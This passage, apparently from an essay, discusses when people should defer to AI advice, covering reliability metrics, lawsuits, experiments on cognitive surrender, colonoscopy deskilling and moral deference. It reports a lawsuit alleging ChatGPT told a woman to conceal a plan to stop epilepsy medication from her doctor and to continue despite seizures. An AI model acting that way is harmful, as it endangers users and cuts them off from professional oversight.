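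Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, think that people can do without moral trust in AI if developers tell them how reliable a system is. They cite findings that people judge better how far to rely on a system when they see a reliability score, such as an F1 score. This score combines precision (P), the share of a system's alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real cases it detects:

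F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A patient might need more than this number. Suppose 100 people in a group have a medical emergency. One program detects 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.8. Another detects all 100 and raises 50 false alarms. Its recall is 1 and its precision is about 0.67, which also gives an F1 score of 0.8. With the first program, 20 people who need urgent care go home without it. Most patients would much prefer the second, because a missed emergency can be fatal and a false alarm usually wastes only time and money. Developers can meet this objection to Dorsch and Deroy's proposal by reporting the two kinds of error separately.

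Hatherley's claim that AI systems have no motives is also less certain than it was in 2020, when most medical AI classified images or made predictions. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues report in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic's researchers have since found representations inside Claude that correspond to states such as desperation and calm and influence its behaviour. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that this finding shows much, because Anthropic trains Claude on descriptions of itself in human terms. Even a system with something like motives would lack a physician's legal and professional obligations.

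### What the adviser owes

A physician has a fiduciary obligation to use her authority to serve the patient and not herself. Hatherley traces this obligation to the patient's vulnerability and the power this gives the physician. Hatherley also suggests that a patient's trust obliges the clinician to do what the patient trusts her to do. Mainz denies that trust creates obligations. He imagines a patient named Smith, a Jehovah's Witness, who refuses a blood transfusion from his daughter. Smith trusts his clinician, Jones, not to tell Smith's atheist wife that the transfusion would have saved him. Jones stays silent and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Jones had a moral obligation to keep the secret, whatever confidentiality law required.

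Many readers will think that Jones did have one, so the example settles less than Mainz hopes. But a physician's main duties don't depend on trust, since he owes them equally to a patient who distrusts him. Farahany points out that chatbot companies owe users no such duties, because a chatbot isn't a healthcare provider and has no fiduciary duty. This affects whether it is rational to defer, as well as what redress is available. A patient who knows that her physician could be punished for putting his own interests first has some reason to expect that he won't. A user has to ask whether the developer gains when she keeps using its product. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude shouldn't encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, but this is a company's stated aim, which a user can't enforce the way a patient can enforce a duty.

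Physicians must also obtain informed consent, so a surgeon should explain an operation's risks and alternatives before the patient agrees to it. Chatbots usually give a general warning that AI can make mistakes, which doesn't explain the risks of the particular advice. Zhou, Tu and Mittal (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings help by giving 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a structured explanation of the risks, which in some versions dealt specifically with health. The fuller warnings reduced trust, especially the health-specific ones, but didn't make people more confident in deciding whether to rely on the AI. A surgeon can also ask whether the patient has understood and answer questions about her case, while a chatbot user has to work out for herself how an on-screen warning applies to her.

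### Who answers for bad advice

In another comparison in Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith explain that they want Claude to use its judgment, just as people trust experienced senior professionals to use theirs. Wimmer and colleagues, writing for the Integrity Institute, object that professionals get this freedom because they are accountable as well as skilled. Professionals have licences, and their clients can sue them, their employers can fire them, and their professional bodies can strike them off. Claude gets the same freedom without these checks. Wimmer and colleagues also worry that if people come to say that Claude "decided" something, they will forget that Anthropic built and deployed it.

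Farahany similarly criticizes the industry as a whole, arguing that people are transferring their trust from institutions that have to answer for their mistakes to systems whose makers explicitly refuse to. Askell and Carlsmith present one aspect of this as an advantage, since a knowledgeable friend can speak frankly where a professional might be overcautious for fear of liability. Both points can be true, because the threat of a lawsuit makes some doctors order useless tests but also makes them check the doses they prescribe.

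Wimmer and colleagues go too far when they write that there is "no liability to attach". Nobody can sue Claude, but people can sue the company behind a chatbot, and several did in 2026. Two of these suits try to hold OpenAI to rules written for human practitioners. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that a Florida pastor accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard people who seek health advice. Bonk (2026) covered the same suit on 22 July in *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the plaintiff argues that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

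It is unclear how such cases will end. Meghan O'Connor, a health lawyer quoted in MedCity News' *What Happens When Patients Trust AI Over Their Doctor?*, expects the question to take years of litigation and the answers to depend heavily on the facts. She thinks a disclaimer might not protect a company whose marketing encouraged people to treat its chatbot's answers as diagnoses. She also thinks courts are unlikely to put much blame on patients for trusting a tool presented as authoritative. The claimant therefore can't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have to compensate her for bad legal advice, whereas she would know that she could sue a lawyer for malpractice.

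A user who may not be able to recover her losses if an AI system is wrong has a reason to be careful about large and irreversible decisions, even if this doesn't make the system's forecast less accurate. Suppose a lawyer and a system each have an 80 percent chance of correctly predicting what a court would do in her case, and a mistake would cost her $30,000. If she could recover half of that from the lawyer and nothing from the system, her expected loss would be $3,000 with the lawyer and $6,000 with the system. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3,000 more for the lawyer's advice.

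People who also consult a professional may recover some of this protection. O'Connor says that once a patient tells a physician about inaccurate AI advice, failing to correct it could amount to malpractice. She advises physicians to correct the mistake and document the conversation. This protects patients only if they mention the advice. In another suit against OpenAI, the parents of a software engineer from Seattle say that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medication. According to the Hebrew news report *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"; גואטה, 2026), they allege that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. If the parents are right, the chatbot kept her from telling her doctor, who was the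 person most likely to see that the plan was wrong and had a duty to tell her so.

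## What experiments show about how people defer to AI

Raz's reply to the surrender argument works only for people whose deference depends on how reliable the advice is, so a high rate of following advice isn't by itself evidence of surrender. Someone who accepts 95 of every 100 answers from an excellent system may be acting sensibly, unless she would accept just as many from a poor one.

To test this, experimenters need to give people both right and wrong answers and record what they do with each.

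| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person adopts it | Correct following | Mistaken following |
| The person rejects it | Mistaken overriding | Correct overriding |

The overall rate of agreement hides these differences. Suppose a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and two people each accept 90 of the 100. If the first rejects 10 answers at random, she will accept about 9 wrong ones. If the second rejects 8 wrong answers and 2 right ones, she will accept only 2 wrong ones.

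Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that researchers haven't settled on one measure of reliance. Ten of the experiments count how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance). Another ten have people answer before they see the advice, then count how often they switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. This finer measure leaves out cases in which a person agreed with the AI only because she already had the same answer.

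People score better on all these measures when they can tell right answers from wrong ones, but rational deference requires less than that. The claimant can't tell whether a forecast about her trial is right, but she could still stop relying on the system if she learned that its forecasts are often wrong.

### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total and preregistered them, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Participants answered seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people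 think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot's advice, and they typed the final answers themselves.

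People who worked alone answered 46 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71 percent correctly when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. The chatbot group's figures include questions on which they never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they adopted 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

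Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. Their accuracy rose much less, from 46 percent to about 51 percent, giving right and wrong chatbot answers equal weight. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each question. Time pressure lowered accuracy whether or not people had help, but it did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Those who opened the chat under time pressure may not have distinguished the two at all, since they adopted 67 percent of its right answers and 72 percent of its wrong ones.

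The third experiment tested whether pay and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The other group got neither money nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, pay and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20 percent to 42 percent, and the share of its right answers that they adopted from 88 percent to 92 percent.

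| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the group without pay or feedback, rejection rates for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly, though they had in the first experiment, so it is uncertain how much people notice wrong answers when they have no special reason to look for them. People were more likely to adopt wrong answers if they reported more trust in AI, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

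### Offloading and surrender

Shaw and Nave describe cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own without evaluating it. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about the problem, as when someone uses a calculator for one step.

Surrender and offloading are different ways of thinking, which the experiments could not observe, so Shaw and Nave inferred them from people's answers. They looked at every case in which a person consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. They counted the case as surrender if the person adopted that answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly. By this measure, 73 percent of the cases were surrender and 20 percent were offloading. In the other 7 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong. When people received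 pay and feedback, surrender fell to 58 percent and offloading rose to 37 percent.

The measure doesn't fit the definitions well. A participant who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as surrendering, although she had scrutinised it. One who read the answer, ignored it and solved the puzzle alone would count as offloading, although she had delegated nothing. A person who trusted a rigged calculator would also count as surrendering. It is safer to treat these percentages as measures of how often people followed wrong answers or correctly overrode them than as evidence of what they were thinking.

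### Whether following was reasonable

Shaw and Nave didn't tell participants how often the chatbot would be wrong. Participants probably expected it to perform like the assistants they already knew, which don't get half of short puzzles wrong. The researchers had to give GPT-4o hidden instructions to make it fail that often.

Suppose a participant expected to solve 46 percent of the puzzles herself and expected the chatbot to solve 90 percent, with independent errors. Whenever their answers differed, she should have thought the chatbot's answer more than 80 percent likely to be right. Following it would then have been reasonable, even though she would have adopted nearly all of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal when the system is better than the person.

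Someone who knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time might still have had little reason to resist it. If she had always adopted its answers, she would have got about 50 percent right, slightly more than the average person working alone without pay. But people who received pay and feedback were trying harder, and the chatbot didn't help them on average. They got 64 percent right without it and 63 percent with it.

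Participants could also have checked the chatbot's answers, which makes it harder to excuse them for following the wrong ones. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, so ten cents must be wrong. The claimant can't check a forecast about her trial this way. However, participants in the first experiment earned no bonus for being right, so those who expected the chatbot to be reliable had little reason to spend time checking it.

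The confidence ratings from the third experiment are more worrying. People rated each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. The ratings still had some value, since the answers people felt surer of were more often correct. But the claimant can't assume she would feel less sure if the system's forecast were bad.

The results show that people often adopt wrong answers they could have caught. Participants in the first two experiments never found out how often the chatbot had failed, so the results don't show that people would keep following a system they knew to be unreliable. To test that, an experimenter would have to give groups chatbots of different quality, show each group its chatbot's record, and compare how often the groups followed their chatbots.

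### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't assess an AI's answer may also suspend judgment. Keren based his objection to the track-record argument on this option. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people choose it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and it was wrong almost every time. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, and the researchers counted both as suspending judgment.

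In the first four experiments, people with access to AI advice chose whether to ask for it. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they suspended judgment.

| Share of questions on which people suspended judgment | No money, no AI | No money, AI | Money, no AI | Money, AI |
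|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 36% | 6% | | |
| Replication with recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | | |
| Money at stake, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI advice nearly eliminated suspension of judgment in every experiment. When no money was at stake, it also reduced the share of right answers from 27.5 percent to 9.2 percent. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

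Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform has a reason to stop saying "I don't know" when a source she thinks is good gives her an answer. Her answer may be reasonable even if it is wrong. Nobody has tested whether people give up suspending judgment to the same extent when the advice is usually right. Stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly, so a person might have done better by following one of them.

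The participants still had little evidence that this source was good. They didn't know which model they were using, and nobody had shown them how accurate it was about films. If they trusted it because other assistants had answered other questions well, they were making the inference that Lack and colleagues call the fallacy of composition. They also gave up many answers they would have got right by themselves. Under Raz's knowability condition, a general impression that AI systems have broad knowledge would not be enough to make this one an authority on film details.

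When money was at stake, suspending judgment was the better choice for people who thought they were less than 50 percent likely to be right. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI answered 27 percent of the questions correctly and 32 percent incorrectly, so they lost about half a cent per question. People with AI answered 16 percent correctly and 76 percent incorrectly, and lost about six cents per question.

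### What incentives show about ability

Money made people somewhat more careful with the film questions. In the experiment with reminders, it lowered the number of questions on which people with access to the AI consulted it from an average of 5.3 out of six to 4.5, and their share of right answers rose from 11 percent to 16 percent. They also suspended judgment more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would have less effect on how often people suspended judgment when they had AI advice, but found no significant evidence of this.

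They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. The film experiments support part of this. Participants could still say "I don't know" or answer from memory, and some did so more often when mistakes cost them money. But people can reject the AI's advice about a film without being able to tell whether it is right, since they may simply decide not to ask for it.

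Shaw and Nave's third experiment is better evidence about people's ability to catch a chatbot's errors. People who were given pay and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and adopted slightly more of its right ones. If pay and feedback had only made them more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the right answers too. At least some of them must have been checking, so some of the people without pay or feedback could probably have caught errors that they accepted.

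Shaw and Nave gave pay and feedback to the same people, so it isn't clear which did more. Pay gives a person a reason to check, and feedback also tells her that the chatbot makes mistakes. The film experiments suggest that money has some effect without feedback, but the tasks are too different to separate the two effects in Shaw and Nave's result.

Participants who were paid for right answers and given feedback on their answers still adopted 58 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it. The group got 45.5 percent of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent when there was no chatbot. Some people must therefore have missed puzzles because of the chatbot that they would have solved by themselves.

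The claimant already has a far larger incentive than 20 cents, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to be her main problem. Motivation can lead her to check what she can of the answer, or to pay for an hour with a lawyer, but it can't enable her to assess the forecast herself. Better incentives make people less likely to follow wrong advice mainly when they can check the answer or recognise that they should ask someone else.

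### Whether deference wears away skill

People who can check an AI's answers now may lose the ability if they stop practising. Lange argued that users who watch for reasons not to defer are less likely to lose their skills. The claimant has little legal skill to lose, but an employment lawyer who let a system assess all her cases might eventually be no better than the claimant at noticing a bad forecast.

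The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking possible growths on the video screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

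Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

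This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose sharply, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors were therefore busier, and their patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

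The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3 percent, also lower than the 28.4 percent doctors had achieved without it, though this difference could be due to chance. The drop could have occurred because doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, but heavier workloads or patients with fewer adenomas could also explain it. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

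Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If the doctors had started to hurry, the fall in their detection rate would reflect a loss of care, which a doctor can correct more easily than a loss of skill.

A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth, such as an adenoma) of five millimetres or more.

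| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was gone differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the trial did not show that they learned anything lasting from it.

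Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline in Poland may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI entirely. That would be reassuring about their ability but less reassuring about everyday practice, since most doctors who adopt such a system will keep using it.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

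Other studies of colonoscopy are also more encouraging than the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in unaided detection over three years. An editorial on that research, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better afterwards, though the study included only six doctors.

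The worry extends beyond colonoscopy. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports evidence of skill loss among software engineers as well as physicians. It also cites a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, though the survey didn't measure how many had lost them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of a decline after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. Given the later Norwegian trial, it is too early to say that deferring to AI generally destroys clinical skill.

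### Showing people the evidence

If people adopt wrong answers because checking takes effort, showing them the evidence might help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for how certain it was. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used without leaving the screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

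One group saw the AI's verdict with reasons for it, another saw the verdict with reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw the verdict with no explanation. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Overall, people used the verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. They also used it more often when the AI was more certain.

This difference of about 37 points is much larger than those Shaw and Nave found among people without pay or feedback, and close to the 34 points they found among people who received both. The evidence in the documents may not explain this difference. Every group could open them, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without them. Participants also knew their task was to decide whether to rely on the AI, which would make most people more critical. And rejecting a verdict was easy, because they could ask for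 more research instead of finding the right answer themselves.

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but they did change how people checked. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document for every claim, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that saw one. Some participants used the explanations to find errors in the AI's reasoning, but others apparently read them in place of some of the evidence. Participants tended to rely on the explanations if they trusted the AI more and on the documents if they trusted it less.

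People who do read the evidence may still judge it badly. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible. The claimant could make the same mistake if the system backed its forecast with precise percentages from an unreliable website. The documents in the experiment were also directly relevant to whether each claim was true, while the claimant can learn much less about her own case from court decisions in other people's cases.

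People are probably more likely to check evidence when it is easy to reach. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, participants who were given links to outside sources opened at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In the fact-checking study, where the documents were one click away on the same screen, all but three people opened at least one. An AI legal assistant would make checking easier if it showed the relevant passage of a court decision beside each claim about it, instead of only supplying a link.

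Raees and Papangelis found that explanations had mixed effects across the experiments they reviewed, and sometimes led people to follow wrong advice more often. Cognitive forcing was one of the methods that helped. It includes making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Answering first gives a person an independent opinion to compare with the AI's answer.

This also means that many experiments may make people look more careful than they usually are. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, people generally answered before seeing the AI's answer, so that the researchers could tell who had changed their minds. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues required this, and ordinary chatbots don't either. Twenty of the studies also used people without expertise in the task, so their results may not apply to a lawyer or physician using AI at work. The claimant can follow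 the same procedure by writing down what she thinks her case is worth, and why, before she asks the system.

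## Whether moral and personal decisions are different

The puzzles and film questions in these experiments had answers that the researchers could look up, unlike the question of whether a couple should marry, or whether a son owes his difficult father another visit. Raz thought that people should decide some questions for themselves even if somebody else would decide better. His service conception therefore includes the independence condition, under which an adviser's answer may replace a person's own assessment only where deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself.

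### Choices worth making oneself

Suppose an AI system is much better than couples at predicting whether their marriages will last, and it tells a woman to leave her boyfriend and marry a colleague. If she wanted only a lasting marriage, she would have the same kind of reason to follow the advice as the claimant has to accept a good forecast of her trial. But she may also want to have chosen her husband herself, and making the system more accurate would not satisfy that wish.

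Kirby traces the condition to Raz's view that autonomous people partly create their own moral world. They help determine what is valuable for them by taking up projects, commitments and relationships. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner describes such a person as a part-author of her life and says others can reasonably ask her what she has made of it.

Choosing for oneself can also change which answer is right. A school leaver may have equally good reasons to become a nurse or a carpenter. Once she commits to carpentry, she gains reasons to finish her apprenticeship and to care about joinery that she wouldn't have had as a nurse. Before she chooses, even a perfect adviser can't tell which career she has more reason to pursue, because some of her reasons don't exist yet.

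Kirby points out that Raz uses "autonomy" for two things. One is a principle of rationality, that people should act on their own judgment of what they ought to do, all things considered. Raz says reason never justifies abandoning this principle. The other is the value of shaping one's own life, which is a reason that others can outweigh. Raz's reply to the surrender argument relies on the principle of rationality. That reply could show that the woman who marries the colleague is rational, but she would still have lost some of the say in her own life that the independence condition protects.

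The condition doesn't cover every important decision. Choosing the right antibiotic may save a patient's life, but hardly anyone shapes their own life through that kind of choice. The condition also allows advice. The woman could ask the system why it expects her relationship to fail, and think about the answer, without letting it choose for her.

### Why moral deference seems odd

People don't create moral requirements by choosing projects, so the independence condition doesn't obviously apply to moral questions. Many philosophers still think something is wrong with deferring on moral questions. Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. A person who wonders whether the pleasure of a steak justifies an animal's suffering could look it up. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci, 2019) starts from this case and from the contrast between believing a physics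 professor about physics, which seems fine, and believing that capital punishment is wrong because a moral expert says so, which seems suspicious.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath asked in 2009 why this difference exists. If moral questions have true answers and some people are better at finding them, it is puzzling that others shouldn't just take their word. Some philosophers treat this puzzle as an objection to moral realism, roughly the view that some moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks.

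Sliwa discusses a standard example in which Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat, realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Few people would object if the friend had told her how farmers treat pigs and she had drawn her own conclusion. People object to what she does because she takes the moral conclusion itself on trust.

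In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills holds that acting well takes moral understanding as well as moral knowledge. Understanding is a set of abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. If Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her, she may be unable to explain why or to work out whether the same objection applies to eggs. Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*), rather than someone who merely has access to one.

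According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, both Hills and McGrath argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. When Eleanor orders the lentils, she does the right thing because of what her friend said, not because of what happens to pigs. This would explain the contrast with physics. An engineer who takes a physical constant on trust can build an equally good bridge, and nobody cares whether the engineer appreciated the reasons for the constant.

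### In defence of moral deference

A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives people moral knowledge at best, not moral understanding, but denies that they would do better to disregard it. If Eleanor ignores a friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong, she gains no understanding and keeps eating meat. She could instead stop now and think about the reasons later.

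Moral deference can also be the responsible choice for someone who is unsure or has reason to distrust herself. A manager might discover that a close friend has been padding his expenses. Suspecting that loyalty is making the offence look trivial, she asks a colleague whose fairness she has seen for years, and follows his advice to report it. If she insisted on working it out alone, her mistakes might harm other people while she learned to judge such cases. Even *Moral testimony pessimism* (2014), which defends the case against moral testimony, accepts that a virtuous person will sometimes properly rely on others.

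Sliwa rejects the idea that moral testimony is especially suspect, and she also disputes Hills's account of understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience contributes so much to it. This brings understanding closer to knowledge, but it only partly answers the worry about Eleanor, who has learned one moral truth from her friend and may still be poor at finding the next.

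Moral deference may also seem odd because people are unsure who the moral experts are. Physicists make predictions that others can check, and they agree about most of their subject. People who disagree about capital punishment usually also disagree about who is a good judge of it. Refusing to defer to an ethics professor may therefore be ordinary caution about an adviser whose record nobody can check. This probably explains much of the unease, but perhaps not all of it, since relying on Google Morals still seems wrong to many people when they are told to assume it is reliable. They may, however, find that hard to assume.

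Covaci sets these doubts aside by supposing that people can identify reliable moral experts. She argues that a single act of deference shows little, and that the problem is repeated deference. Each time someone defers, they miss a chance to exercise their capacity for practical deliberation, the ability to work out what to do. On this view, repeated deference is bad to the extent that it interferes with that capacity, though other considerations can outweigh the harm. The same applies to decisions about one's own interests, so moral decisions are not a special case.

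### What AI changes

Covaci's argument seems more relevant to AI systems than to friends, because a chatbot won't get tired of being asked what to do about every dinner, apology and family quarrel, as a friend would. Her argument still depends on whether people who stop deliberating get worse at it. The evidence on this kind of loss is mixed even for colonoscopy, where researchers can count what doctors find, and the loss would be much harder to measure in moral judgment.

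AI systems haven't made moral experts easier to identify either. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites research by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. But the raters had only their own moral views to judge by, so their ratings show that people find the advice appealing, not that it is right. There is no record of correct answers to test a system's moral verdicts against, so a user will find it hard to meet Raz's knowability condition on moral questions.

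Landes and colleagues think deference to language models is especially inappropriate because the models produce likely text without any commitment to truth. This objection seems too broad, since it would apply equally to the models' legal forecasts, which may be worth following if they are accurate. They also argue, more convincingly, that a source's indifference to truth doesn't matter if the user judges its reasons for herself, since a good point about animal suffering is still good when a liar makes it.

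### Three questions about one settlement

When the claimant asks whether to accept $40,000, she is asking how the law applies to her case, what would serve her stated aims, and what she ought to care about. A system can answer all three questions with "accept", but she has less reason to defer on the second than on the first, and less still on the third.

The case for deferring is strongest on the question of employment law, where the independence condition is easy to satisfy. The answer doesn't depend on her values, someone could test the system against real court decisions, and she has no wish to express herself through the answer.

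The system also needs a correct description of her aims to work out which choice would serve them. Suppose it correctly estimates that she has a 40 percent chance of winning $110,000 at trial, and that a trial would cost her $10,000 whether she wins or loses. Going to trial is then worth $44,000 − $10,000 = $34,000 on average, $6,000 less than the offer. If she cares only about the average amount of money, she should accept. She can leave the arithmetic to the system, but she is the better judge of whether it has described her aims correctly. She may have written that she wants the most money when she mainly wants a judge to hear what happened.

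She can't work out from the calculation whether a public hearing is worth giving up $6,000 and taking a 60 percent chance of ending up $10,000 out of pocket. The answer depends partly on what kind of life she wants, and the independence condition gives her a reason to decide that herself. It may also be a moral question. If the employer underpaid her former colleagues too, and the settlement requires her to keep quiet, she has to consider what she owes them. She has no record of the system's past verdicts on such questions to rely on. If Hills is right, signing or refusing just because the system recommended it would also leave out part of what makes the choice a good one.

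The system can help with this last question without answering it. It could give her the average cost of a hearing and her chance of losing, and point out that a public judgment might help her colleagues claim their own wages. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission, which passes on second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which leads the learner to first-hand knowledge. Unlike a verdict, which can only transmit, a consideration can propagate if the claimant sees for herself why it matters. She can probably see why her colleagues' wages matter, since that takes no legal training, but she still has to take the 60 percent on trust.

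An adviser that offers only considerations can still steer her by choosing which ones to mention. If the system describes the stress of a trial in detail and never mentions the colleagues, she may still think the decision was her own. She can ask for the best case against the option she favours, but she may not notice what both answers leave out.

### Whether people respond to the reasons

Explanations protect a user's judgment only if she responds to them. Landes and colleagues tested whether people do, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

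In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half of the participants believed it came from a human philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source did not significantly affect how far the advice moved them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries also generally trusted human moral advisers more, but still tended to shift their judgments towards an AI's advice.

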